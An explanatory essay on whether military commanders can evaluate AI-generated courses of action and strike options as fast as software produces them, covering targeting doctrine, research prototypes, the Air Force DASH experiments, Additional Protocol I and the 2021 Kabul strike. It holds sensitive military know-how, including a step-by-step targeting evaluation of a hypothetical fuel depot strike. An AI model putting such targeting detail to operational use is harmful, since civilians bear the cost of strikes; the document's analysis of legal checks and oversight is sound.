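# Speed and responsibility: whether commanders can evaluate military options as fast as AI generates them

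## How commanders receive and judge options

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes options to a military commander, who keeps the formal authority to decide. An option may be a course of action (a plan for carrying out a military task, usually one of several alternatives), a target, or a pairing of a weapon with a target. Officers used to draft all of these by hand. Recent systems produce them far faster, but it is much less clear that anyone can judge them faster.

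Before adopting an option, a commander has to ask whether the facts behind it are right, whether it makes military sense, whether the law of war allows it and whether it is ethically acceptable. Evaluating an option means answering these questions well enough to have reasons for the decision. Approving an option means authorising it, which a commander can do without evaluating it. The debate is about whether commanders can evaluate options as fast as AI generates them, and who is responsible for the result if they cannot.

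### Planning an operation

Military staffs plan in a set order of steps. The US Army calls its version the military decision-making process. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook for junior leaders, covers receipt and analysis of the mission, then the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action, and finally the written order.

Suppose a brigade receives an order to take a bridge within two days. The staff work out what the order requires, what they know about the defenders, the ground and the townspeople, and how much time they have. An Army rule of thumb is that a headquarters leaves two-thirds of the available time to its subordinate units, so this staff has about sixteen hours to plan. They draft several courses of action, such as an assault across the bridge behind smoke and artillery fire, a night crossing at a ford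 upstream, and a march around the town to cut off the defenders. They play through each plan on a map, with one officer making the enemy's moves, to find where it could fail. Then they compare the plans on criteria such as speed, expected losses and danger to the town, and brief the commander, who picks one, changes it or sends the staff back to revise them.

A military lawyer, called the staff judge advocate in the American forces, comments during this process. The lawyer might point out that the artillery plan would drop shells on an occupied apartment block, and ask whether the ford would work just as well.

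Staff officers do much of the judging before the commander sees any options. Officers who plan a river crossing, for example, know why they rejected a shallower ford nearer the town, and they can explain it when the commander asks. When software drafts the plan, no officer gains that knowledge through drafting, so someone has to build it up afterwards.

Staffs often fall short of the textbook, though. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught the process, describes staffs that habitually produce one plan the commander has already directed, plus two throwaways. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduced a new handbook to try to reverse negative trends observed in planning exercises, and stressed that staffs need time and training to master the method. Neither gives figures. Still, AI-assisted planning should be compared with how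 staffs actually planned, which sometimes involved no real comparison of options.

### Choosing and striking targets

Targeting means selecting targets, ranking them and matching a suitable response to each. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), an American doctrine manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, divides the targeting cycle into six phases, which can overlap. A fuel depot at the edge of a village would pass through them roughly as follows.

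1. The commander sets objectives and priorities, and lays down who may validate targets.
2. Analysts study the enemy's fuel supply as a system, identify the depot as a part whose loss would matter, and build a file on it. The target must comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the commander's orders on when troops may use force.
3. Specialists work out which weapon would destroy the depot and estimate the harm to the village.
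4. The commander receives a draft list of prioritised targets and approves it, rejects it or approves it with changes. Component commands then assign forces to the targets.
5. The unit that received the task plans the mission, checks that the depot still matters and is where the file puts it, and strikes.
6. Analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to strike again.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow a casualty estimate, or any other mechanical or numeric process, to make the phase 4 decision alone when a strike might kill or injure civilians. The estimate informs the commander's judgement of proportionality (the legal ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated). If concerns about civilian harm exceed the limits set for the region, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.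 Under the Joint Chiefs' manual, planners also pass along the reasoning behind each target, because mission planners do better work when they know why they were given it.

All this describes deliberate targeting, in which staffs know of the target beforehand and plan against it. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations already under way, usually within the current 24-hour period, such as a missile launcher that leaves its shelter. The staff then follow a shorter sequence, which American officers call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They detect the launcher, confirm its identity and exact position, and keep it under observation. In the "target" step they check the law and the rules of engagement, estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon and decide whether to strike. According to the manual, this step can be slow because it has so many requirements. The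 same general standards of rigour apply as in deliberate targeting, though the staff may know less about the target when they strike.

American doctrine addressed decisions made under time pressure well before the current AI systems. Commanders are expected to coordinate and decide as much as possible in advance, and to state how much risk to civilians and to their own troops they will accept. That seems sensible for a launcher of a known type, but it is harder to apply to a target nobody had thought of until a few minutes ago.

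NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* similarly warns that calling something a "target" does not mean that forces may lawfully attack it; someone must make a legal assessment before any engagement. NATO also lists timeliness among its principles, meaning that targeting needs considerable lead time so that specialists can give their advice. These procedures do not cover close combat or self-defence.

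### What the software does

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees; developers now train systems on large volumes of data. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts the systems by function. Descriptive systems organise data that sensors have collected, predictive systems estimate how an enemy will respond or whether a given person has links to an armed group, and prescriptive systems recommend an action. A single product can do all three.

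During the brigade's mission analysis, such software could merge satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages into a picture of the defenders. It could then draft courses of action, simulate the enemy's replies to each and give the staff a ranked list. In targeting, it could identify the fuel depot in an image, nominate it as a target, rank its priority and suggest a weapon based on location, effect and likely civilian harm. The software has no formal role in approval.

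By September 2024, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues, most reported uses of AI were in campaigns and individual engagements, with few details about its use in strategy. Their longest American example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017 to search drone video with computer vision. Analysts had been watching the footage by eye, and by 2019 there were more than four million hours of it. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, combines intelligence, proposes targets and helps officers plan strikes.

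Wood and colleagues write that decision-support systems can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, where "evaluate" means that the software assigns scores. A commander who sees a score of 87 beside a plan has learned something, but has no reasons for adopting the plan without knowing what went into the score. Nadibaidze and colleagues have reservations about the word "support", because some systems appear to diminish the human role in a decision instead of helping it. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that armed forces must design and use these tools only to support human decision-making, never to hinder or replace it.

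### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A decision-support system produces a list, a map or a recommendation, and a person must act on it before any force is used. A military force may use the two together by passing targets from the software to a weapon with autonomous functions. Wood and colleagues still insist on discussing them separately because an objection to one often fails against the other. The common complaint that people rely too heavily on decision support, for example, applies only when a person makes the decision.

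Writers on both technologies describe the human role by reference to a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting:

- A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person authorises the action.
- A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it.
- A human is *off the loop* when the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene.

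Decision support normally leaves a human in the loop. This means that a person has control over the decision, but it implies very little about what that person knows or has considered. An officer is in the loop whether they study a target for an hour or click "approve" after a glance. Drawing on earlier research on weapons with autonomous functions, Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement, and that the person may end up as a rubber stamp.

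### General Murray's map board

Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* reports a 2021 speech by General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, to a conference on the law of future war. Murray said he had made life-and-death decisions almost every day as a commander in Afghanistan, usually around a map board or digital display with his intelligence, operations and fire support officers. The command's lawyer was also there and "always got a say", and the discussions took some time. In a war of long-range missiles, drone swarms and jammed sensors, he warned, "you're not going to have 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard". Murray asked how the Army would solve this but gave no answer, and it seemed to the reporter that the speakers who followed didn't either.

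The speech described two kinds of time pressure. In one, the enemy sets the deadline by sending a hundred or more drones at an American force, too many for a human to decide on each one before they arrive. Murray was willing to let automation fire on unmanned targets that meet preset criteria, and said the Army already does so with guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The Patriot air-defence missile also has an automatic mode, and Breaking Defense noted that Patriot batteries in that mode mistakenly killed three American and British pilots in 2003.

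In the Army's Project Convergence exercises of 2020, AI detected possible targets in satellite images and passed them to artillery batteries in tens of seconds, instead of the usual tens of minutes. A human approved every order before it went to the guns. Murray wanted to keep requiring human approval for any lethal attack on people.

The rule requires a person to approve each strike on human beings, but if the forecast is right, the conversation that used to inform the approval, which included a lawyer, will seldom take place. Murray had grounds for optimism about the machines, because experimental algorithms were recognising vehicles with about 98.8 percent accuracy, while the Army of the Cold War had passed tank gunners who got 80 percent of their flash cards right. But recognising a tank is only the first step in evaluating an attack on it. Breaking Defense also warned that automation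 bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite available evidence against it, could leave soldiers clicking "okay" on whatever the computer suggests.

### The argument in five steps

Murray was talking mostly about the pace of battle. The concern about AI-generated options is broader, since it covers whole plans as well as single shots, and it applies even where no missile is on its way. Set out as an argument, it runs:

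1. A commander may adopt an option only after evaluating it.
2. Evaluation takes human time, and that time does not shrink when the generation of options speeds up.
3. AI delivers options faster than that time allows.
4. Under pressure, commanders adopt unevaluated options instead of discarding them.
5. So commanders adopt options without evaluating them.

Premises 2 and 3 together imply only a backlog. A commander who receives a hundred plans and has time to study three could study three and discard the rest, losing nothing but some computing power. The backlog becomes dangerous only if premise 4 also holds. Premise 1 is needed to conclude that the result is wrong, and not just that busy headquarters behave this way.

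All four premises have critics. Some dispute premise 1 and would let a commander judge a class of options or a set of rules in advance, instead of judging each option separately. Some doubt premise 2 because they think software can take over part of the legal and ethical weighing. Others dispute premise 3, arguing that a fast supply of options does not create a deadline for deciding on them. Premise 4 is a claim about how people behave under pressure, and the evidence on it comes from experiments and recent wars, including the campaign against Iran.

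## How fast AI generates options, and how good they are

Premise 3 was that AI delivers options faster than people can evaluate them. AI's speed is easy to show, but it is harder to say how many of the options differ in ways that matter and how many are good.

Planning software mainly generates options either by trying thousands of arrangements in a simulation and keeping those that score best, or by using a language model to write a plan from a description of the mission. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a system that would combine AI methods with fixed rules and run from mission analysis to the final choice of a plan. They value the rules because officers can follow how a rule-based system reached its answer, which is much harder with a network trained end to end. They also warn that secrecy makes it difficult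 to judge how mature any real system is. The public evidence therefore comes from research prototypes and what armed forces choose to release.

### Search and simulation

In *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), Schubert, Hansen and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency describe a program that searches for ways to position a defending force. In their example, sixteen enemy platoons advance along known routes across Rådmansö, outside the Swedish town of Norrtälje. The defending commander has up to sixteen platoons to place in fourteen areas. That allows as many as 14^16 arrangements, or about two billion billion, so the program can only sample them.

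1. It starts with 256 arrangements, chosen to spread across the whole range of possibilities.
2. It plays each one through. When opposing platoons meet in a box, the program looks up the losses in US Army tables, according to the types of unit, the ratio of forces and which side had time to prepare.
3. It scores the result.
4. It makes new arrangements out of good ones, either by moving a single platoon to another box or by mixing two arrangements. Each new arrangement joins the pool and the worst one drops out.
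5. It stops when seventeen rounds in a row bring nothing new into the best forty.

With ten platoons, the program examined about 4,500 arrangements, which took an average of 456 seconds on twelve processor cores. The score is the enemy combat value left at the end, plus 0.2 times the defender's losses, minus 0.1 times the enemy's losses, and lower is better. The ranking depends only on this formula and the simulation. The simulation leaves out terrain and weather, the enemy never changes its route in response to the defence, and the formula has no term for the people who live on Rådmansö. If the simulated fighting has the same result, an arrangement that puts five platoons in a village scores the same as one that puts them in a wood. A programmer could add a penalty for fighting near houses, but someone would have to decide how large it should be.

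### Language models as planners

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) of the US Army Research Laboratory used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, instead of a search to generate plans. They gave it a mission (cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective), a description of the terrain, a list of every unit with its position, and excerpts from doctrine on manoeuvres such as the flank attack. Within seconds the model returned several plans, each with a name, a short explanation and an order for every unit. The orders could only tell a unit to advance to a point and fight whatever was on the way, or to engage a particular enemy unit. A commander could type objections in ordinary language and receive a revised plan. Goecks and Waytowich estimated that the whole exchange would take a few minutes.

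Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which the game's own software moved the enemy to fixed defensive positions. A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost. They also counted casualties on both sides. They reported that the system produced sound plans faster than a human expert or earlier learning algorithms. To keep the runs comparable, they gave the same two tactical instructions as "human feedback" each time, one of which told both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. The test therefore shows that the model could take a correction, but it gives little evidence of whether a commander would notice what needed correcting. The scenario also contained only friendly and enemy forces.

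Researchers have since built more elaborate systems around models newer than GPT-4 Turbo. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides planning among several agents, because a language model asked for a complete plan in one step may order impossible manoeuvres or use unavailable ammunition. One agent proposes routes, a second estimates each route's chance of success, losses and duration, and a third writes timed orders for bombers and fighters. A rule-based checker then sends back for repair any plan that breaks a physical limit. A simulated opponent, trained to predict where the aircraft will go, then tries to defeat the plan.

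Plans made this way destroyed their target in 61 percent of simulated missions. Plans that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in a single step succeeded in 49 percent, and those from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking in under 3 percent. The choice of opponent could matter even more than the choice of planner. In the easier of two settings, the Qwen plans succeeded 4 percent of the time against the trained opponent, but 67 percent of the time when another language model, GLM-5, ran the defence, though the higher figure seems to come from very few runs. An officer who hears that a plan wins two simulations in three should therefore ask which opponent it was tested against. Like the Swedish researchers, Huang and colleagues measure only military results: success, aircraft lost, ammunition spent and how closely the aircraft kept to their planned paths.

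### When a hundred options are one

The brigade's three plans for taking the bridge are distinct because each puts the troops, the risk and the danger to the townspeople in a different place. A computer could add a hundred versions of the ford crossing that start a minute apart, but the commander would still have only three distinct options.

Schubert and colleagues ran into this problem because many of their best arrangements looked alike, so a list of the top ten would have given a commander hardly any choice. Their answer was to group similar arrangements and show only the best of each group. They measure the difference between two arrangements as

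difference = 1 − (1 − *s*/*n*) × (1 − *v*),

where *s* is the number of platoons that stand in different boxes, *n* is the total number of platoons, and *v* is the gap between the two scores as a share of the full range of scores. Suppose two arrangements of seven platoons differ in the position of one platoon, and their scores lie a tenth of the range apart. The difference is 1 − (6/7 × 0.9), or about 0.23. Identical arrangements get 0.

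With seven platoons, the arrangements fell into 51 groups, only two of which contained any that stopped the enemy. The best group held fourteen arrangements, which on average put between four and five infantry platoons in the same box. Thousands of simulated battles therefore left a commander about two plans worth comparing for the seven-platoon defence. With ten platoons there were 44 groups, and more of them contained arrangements that stopped the enemy.

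The number of groups depends on how much difference the programmer tolerates within a group, and on which differences the measure counts. For evaluation, a better test for grouping plans is whether the reasons for accepting one also apply to the others. Moving one platoon from a wood to a schoolyard barely changes the Swedish measure, but a military lawyer would want to review the plan again. By contrast, ten plans that send different aircraft to drop the same bomb on the same depot at the same hour may need only one estimate of civilian harm.

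### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-known figures on speed come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. DASH builds on an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* explains that thirteen of these belong to battle management, the work of directing forces during an operation. In each 2025 round, programmers from several companies and the Air Force built tools for one of the thirteen decisions, with feedback from serving battle managers. Crews then worked through simulated combat with and without the tools. Most of the results became public through Air Force press releases and interviews with the officers in charge, who called several of them initial.

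In DASH-1, held in April 2025, American and Canadian crews decided what could be done with an object of interest, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. They worked through one scenario unaided, then a similar one with the tools. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reported that average decision time fell seven-fold, and that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions and made errors about as often as people. Since the unaided run came first, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

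DASH-2 followed in July. The task was to choose the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target, along with any supporting aircraft and data links the attack needed. In September, Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, told reporters that human staff made three courses of action in about 16 minutes and AI tools made ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The AI tools were therefore about 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave a much lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), saying that recommendations came sixteen times faster. The two officers did not explain the gap. Neither figure includes the time people need to judge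 the recommendations.

Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody has said how many of the 300 were distinct, but a large share were probably variants, since there are a few hundred ways to combine aircraft, weapons and sensors against one target. A battle manager did not have to read them all, because the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation, and often gave reasons for the ranking. The Air Force has not released how often the top-ranked option was a good one, which would be more useful to know than the total.

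The official account and General Claude's seem to conflict on the quality of the AI's output. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance", but Claude said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He explained that the mistakes were subtle, such as failing to allow for the kind of sensor that particular weather requires, and that people would have to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

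If software makes errors at the same rate as people but produces thirty times as many options, it also produces thirty times as many bad ones. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, a batch of 6,000 solutions would contain about 1,800 invalid ones, and at 90 percent it would still contain 600. It is not clear whether this company was one of the two that produced very large numbers of options. Breaking Defense pointed out that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. An officer would immediately notice a tank assigned to an air mission but might miss a sensor unsuited to low cloud.

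### Ninety-seven percent against forty-eight

In DASH-3, which began in September 2025, the tools had to build complete courses of action. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain faced the same kind of problem, from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes Ohlund as saying that the tools took under a minute and that the best reached 97 percent "viability and tactical validity". People took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options passed.

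These numbers compare the best of the AI tools with human performance in general. The Air Force did not publish scores for the other tools or for the best human crew. Ohlund gave other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about twenty pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of this material, while the best tools retained all of it. The company that scored 97 percent had also cleaned and reformatted all the documents so that its software could read them.

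The result shows that a well-prepared tool can outperform tired, overloaded people on unfamiliar problems, and many wartime headquarters work in roughly those conditions. It is also evidence that faster plans are not necessarily worse. It does not show that AI plans better than an experienced staff working on familiar problems.

### What "viable" measured

The Air Force has not published a definition of "viable" or "tactically valid". According to Ohlund, the DASH-3 tools considered risk, fuel, time limits, the mix of forces and their routes. These factors and Claude's example of the wrong sensor suggest that a viable plan was one that the available forces could carry out and an experienced officer would expect to work.

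Law and civilian harm were a minor part of DASH-1 and DASH-2. The DASH-1 tools had to find actions that were "possible, permissible, and desirable", within limits such as the rules of engagement. In DASH-2, risk to civilians was one of dozens of variables that a battle manager considers when choosing a weapon. None of the published results gives a score for lawfulness or expected civilian harm, and there is no report that a military lawyer reviewed the options. Checking options against the rules of engagement is also less than a full legal review, because a permitted type of strike can still be disproportionate in a particular place.

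A plan to strike the fuel depot at the edge of the village with the right bomb, enough fuel and a safe route for the aircraft would be viable in the sense the experiments seem to have used, even if the explosion were likely to kill forty villagers. A commander with a list in which 97 percent of the plans are viable can worry less about fuel and routes, but still has to evaluate whether each one is legal and ethical.

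Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the model underlying DASH, told DefenseScoop that machines should do most of the computation so that people have more time for moral decisions and creative solutions. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund said the DASH work would help future leaders see where to limit machines on ethical grounds. He also used "on the loop" unusually, to mean that the computer makes, ranks and sequences all the recommendations and a person "will then just make some final decisions". By the usual definition that person is still in the loop, but would play a much smaller part in forming the options.

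### Later rounds and fielded tools

Claude blamed the errors in DASH-2 on the two-week schedule, which he said left no time to build in all the checks. He said a tool for real use would take longer. The experiments are therefore good evidence that software can generate options within seconds, but poor evidence of how accurate it can become. The models of late 2026 are stronger and developers can spend months on a product, so error rates in a finished tool could be far lower. Stronger general ability may not be enough, though, because the models in Huang and colleagues' test differed widely when they had to plan in one step. The DASH tools also used unclassified approximations of real data, and in DASH-3 human organisers entered the weather by hand as airfield closures and delays. Real operations could expose errors that could not have occurred in the simulations.

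In May 2026 the Air Force joined the three functions from the 2025 rounds into a single workflow, in which one tool proposed what to do about a target, another matched weapons to it, and a third added the supporting forces. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before and could now finish five or six in that time, or about ten minutes per task. The software presumably accounts for only a small part of this, so the crews were still spending minutes on each task.

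Chaining tools can also compound their errors. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chain is right about 73 percent of the time. The Air Force has not published an accuracy figure for the combined workflow. The analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared, and Ohlund described early trends towards faster decisions and more viable options.

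Another DASH round took place in July 2026. The rules of engagement changed while the crews were working, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. That comes closer to testing legal limits than anything reported from 2025, since an option that was permissible when the software generated it might be prohibited by the time someone approves it. Henley gives no figures on how well the tools or the crews handled the changes.

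Generating courses of action was only one of the thirteen battle-management steps. None of the DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use when Ohlund spoke to reporters in January 2026, but by July the organisers were describing a route for moving successful tools onto classified networks. Other AI software is already in service. Park and colleagues cite reports that Anthropic's language model, which shares General Claude's name, is used in the Maven Smart System to help analyse intelligence and rank potential targets.

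## What evaluating an option requires

Evaluating an option requires many separate checks of its facts, military sense, lawfulness and ethics. A good staff can finish some in seconds, but others can take days.

### The treaty rules

Most of the legal questions come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which allows armed forces to attack only combatants and military objectives. Under article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. A building can therefore stop being a lawful target from one week to the next. When in doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian and that a house or school is not in military use.

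Lawful targets often have civilians nearby. Article 51(5)(b), the rule of proportionality, bans an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 sets out the precautions in attack, which are duties to verify a target and to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. Commanders and planners must:

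- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least keep it as low as they feasibly can;
- decide against any attack that would break the proportionality rule;
- call off or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive;
- give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances rule it out;
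- pick the least dangerous target for civilians when several would bring a similar military advantage.

Article 82 adds that legal advisers must be available "when necessary" to advise commanders at the appropriate level. It does not require a lawyer to review every strike.

A course of action involves more of this work than a single target does. Quéguiner (2006) explains in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that article 57 opens with a duty of constant care to spare civilians, which covers all military operations, including troop movements. The more detailed duties apply to attacks. A staff reviewing the brigade's ford crossing should therefore consider the danger that the whole manoeuvre poses to the townspeople and verify the target of each bombardment within it. Planners may weigh a coordinated attack as a whole, since destroying one bridge over a river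 gains little if the others remain standing. Even so, one plan on a ranked list may contain a dozen targets that need checking.

According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, still binds all six countries. In *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, a report on a 2016 expert meeting, Gisel notes that the ICRC's study of customary law includes proportionality among the rules for both international and civil wars. Quéguiner writes that the duty to verify targets codified existing law. American and Israeli commanders therefore have to do much the same checking and weighing as commanders from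 Germany, which has ratified the treaty.

### "Feasible" precautions and the reasonable commander

How much checking the law requires depends largely on what "feasible" means. When Britain signed the protocol, it took the word to mean whatever was practically possible in all the circumstances, including those relevant to military success. That seemed to let armies put their own interests first, and when Britain ratified the protocol, it added humanitarian considerations to those circumstances. Belgium, Spain and Italy adopted the same reading.

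In Quéguiner's account, the law requires each army to use the most effective means reasonably available to it, though not every army has to own advanced reconnaissance equipment. A commander who is in doubt about a target must get more information before attacking, and bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. Hitting the wrong building is a mistake if the force took every feasible precaution, but a breach of the law by its state if the force neglected checks it could have made.

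Lawyers usually judge proportionality by asking what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided. The phrase comes from a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The committee accepted that commanders with different backgrounds might disagree in close cases, but expected many to agree in clear ones.

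The ICTY's judges gave their own version of the test in *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the case of a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. They asked whether someone in the attacker's position, who was reasonably well informed and made reasonable use of what there was to know, "could have expected excessive civilian casualties".

Under this wording, proportionality depends on what the attacker should have expected, not on the outcome. In one of the shelling incidents, half the victims turned out to be soldiers, but the judges still found the attack disproportionate because of the civilian losses that the attackers should have expected when they planned it. A commander who approves an AI-generated strike option without opening the file has hardly made the reasonable use of information that the wording requires.

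The reasonable-commander test is less helpful for the weighing itself. Gisel found that military manuals mostly offer obvious examples: bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city is disproportionate, and hitting an ammunition dump while a farmer ploughs the next field is not. In research described at the meeting, people with military expertise reacted in radically different ways to similar scenarios. A range of answers can therefore meet the test, but it presupposes that the commander has worked one out.

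### One strike, test by test

Suppose that at noon on Monday the software proposes bombing a fuel depot at the edge of a village at seven that evening. According to its file, the depot supplies a tank battalion. The latest image of the depot is nine days old, and the software estimates that the bombing would kill three civilians.

Evaluating the proposal involves looking up what is already on record, observing the place as it is now, and weighing how much one thing matters against another.

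1. *Is the site off limits? (Lookup.)* An officer compares the coordinates with the no-strike list and the rules of engagement. A clinic 300 metres away is on the list, but the depot is not.
2. *Is it worth hitting? (Lookup, then weighing.)* Intelligence files show how much fuel the battalion burns and where else it could get some. The staff estimate that losing the depot would delay the battalion's next attack by two days, and judge this worth the risk to an aircraft.
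3. *Is it still a military objective? (Fresh observation.)* The old image cannot settle this. A drone arrives on Monday afternoon and films army tankers filling up.
4. *Who else is there? (Fresh observation.)* The drone also films villagers queuing for heating oil until eight in the evening. The software had counted only the people in the nearest houses, so a strike at seven would probably have killed about fifteen civilians. After midnight only two civilian watchmen remain. The staff keep watching through Tuesday to see whether the pattern holds.
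5. *Can the force do less harm? (Lookup, then weighing.)* Weapon tables show that a smaller bomb would still set the tanks alight and would spare the houses. Striking at two in the morning avoids the queue. A warning might save the watchmen as well, but the enemy would use it to drive the fuel away, so the commander decides against one.
6. *Would another target do? (Lookup, then weighing.)* The depot's supplies arrive over a bridge in open country, where a bomb would endanger nobody. If destroying the bridge brought a similar advantage, the commander would have to choose it. Engineers think the enemy could repair it in half a day, so the advantage is much smaller.
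7. *Is the expected harm excessive? (Weighing.)* The commander has to set two deaths against a two-day delay to a tank attack. A Belgian manual that Gisel cites treats an attack on a vital oil depot as proportionate if it might damage a few houses. That is close to this case, but it leaves out the watchmen.
8. *Should the force do it even if it is lawful? (Weighing.)* Some governments set stricter limits than the law does. In Libya in 2011 NATO worked to a "zero expectation" of civilian death or injury, and under that policy the commander would have to reject this strike. Without such a policy, the commander may still decide that a two-day delay is not worth two lives.
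9. *Has anything changed? (Fresh observation.)* The aircrew look again before they release the bomb at two on Wednesday morning. If several families have taken shelter beside the tanks, the crew must hold off.

The evaluation takes 38 hours. If the lookups take half an hour in total and the weighing takes an hour, nearly all the remaining time is spent watching the depot. Software that made every lookup instantaneous would shorten the evaluation by just over 1 percent. The staff also cannot finish the weighing early, because it depends on how many people the drone sees.

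Commanders would divide their time differently for other strikes. They could see at a glance that a strike on a tank firing from open desert passes almost every test. Evaluating the depot strike takes long because civilians use the depot, which is also why the software's estimate was wrong.

### The case for taking time

In October 2023, Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, made a general argument for slower decisions. They argued that extra time lets commanders see more, understand more and develop more options. They apply this to the whole process, not only to the last moment before a strike. They think it oversimplifies targeting to defend decision-support software, as is common, by saying that faster early steps leave commanders more time for the final one.

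Stewart and Hinds' argument about seeing more rests on "pattern of life", the military term for who is present in an area, when they come and go, and how they usually move. Observing this pattern takes as long as the activity itself, and old footage is a poor substitute when circumstances have changed. They also argue that officers come to understand the enemy, the civilians and the weak points of a plan by working through it, so a planner who receives a finished plan from a machine will probably understand the situation less well. They quote General Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". The additional options include waiting, warning civilians, moving other troops into place and not using force at all.

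### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Stewart and Hinds take their main example from the American evacuation of Kabul. On 26 August, an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and more than a hundred civilians at the airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, described what happened next in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). American forces received more than sixty reports of imminent threats, and several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On the morning of the 29th, as many as six drones were watching a compound linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla pulled in. The drones followed it around the city for eight hours. At 4:51 p.m. it backed into another compound, about three kilometres from the airport, and at 4:53 a missile hit it.

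The strike killed three men and seven children, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). Neither the driver nor the car posed a threat. The investigation found no violation of the law of war and attributed the deaths to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

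Stewart and Hinds quote McKenzie as saying, "We did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life", but at the same briefing he stressed that "this was not a rushed strike". The two statements are easier to reconcile if identifying the driver is treated as a separate task from checking who was near him. The strike team had watched the car for eight hours but had about two minutes to study the compound where the missile landed. They fired while the car was stopped because they thought this would reduce the risk to civilians. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reported that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, whom nobody noticed at the time.

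More time would probably have helped with both questions. Several days of surveillance might have shown that the driver was following an ordinary routine, and a longer look at the compound might have revealed the children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the investigation, noted in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* that he had weeks to review data that the strike team had to absorb within hours. But he also knew that children had died there, so he knew what to look for. Even with more time, the team would probably have found less than he did.

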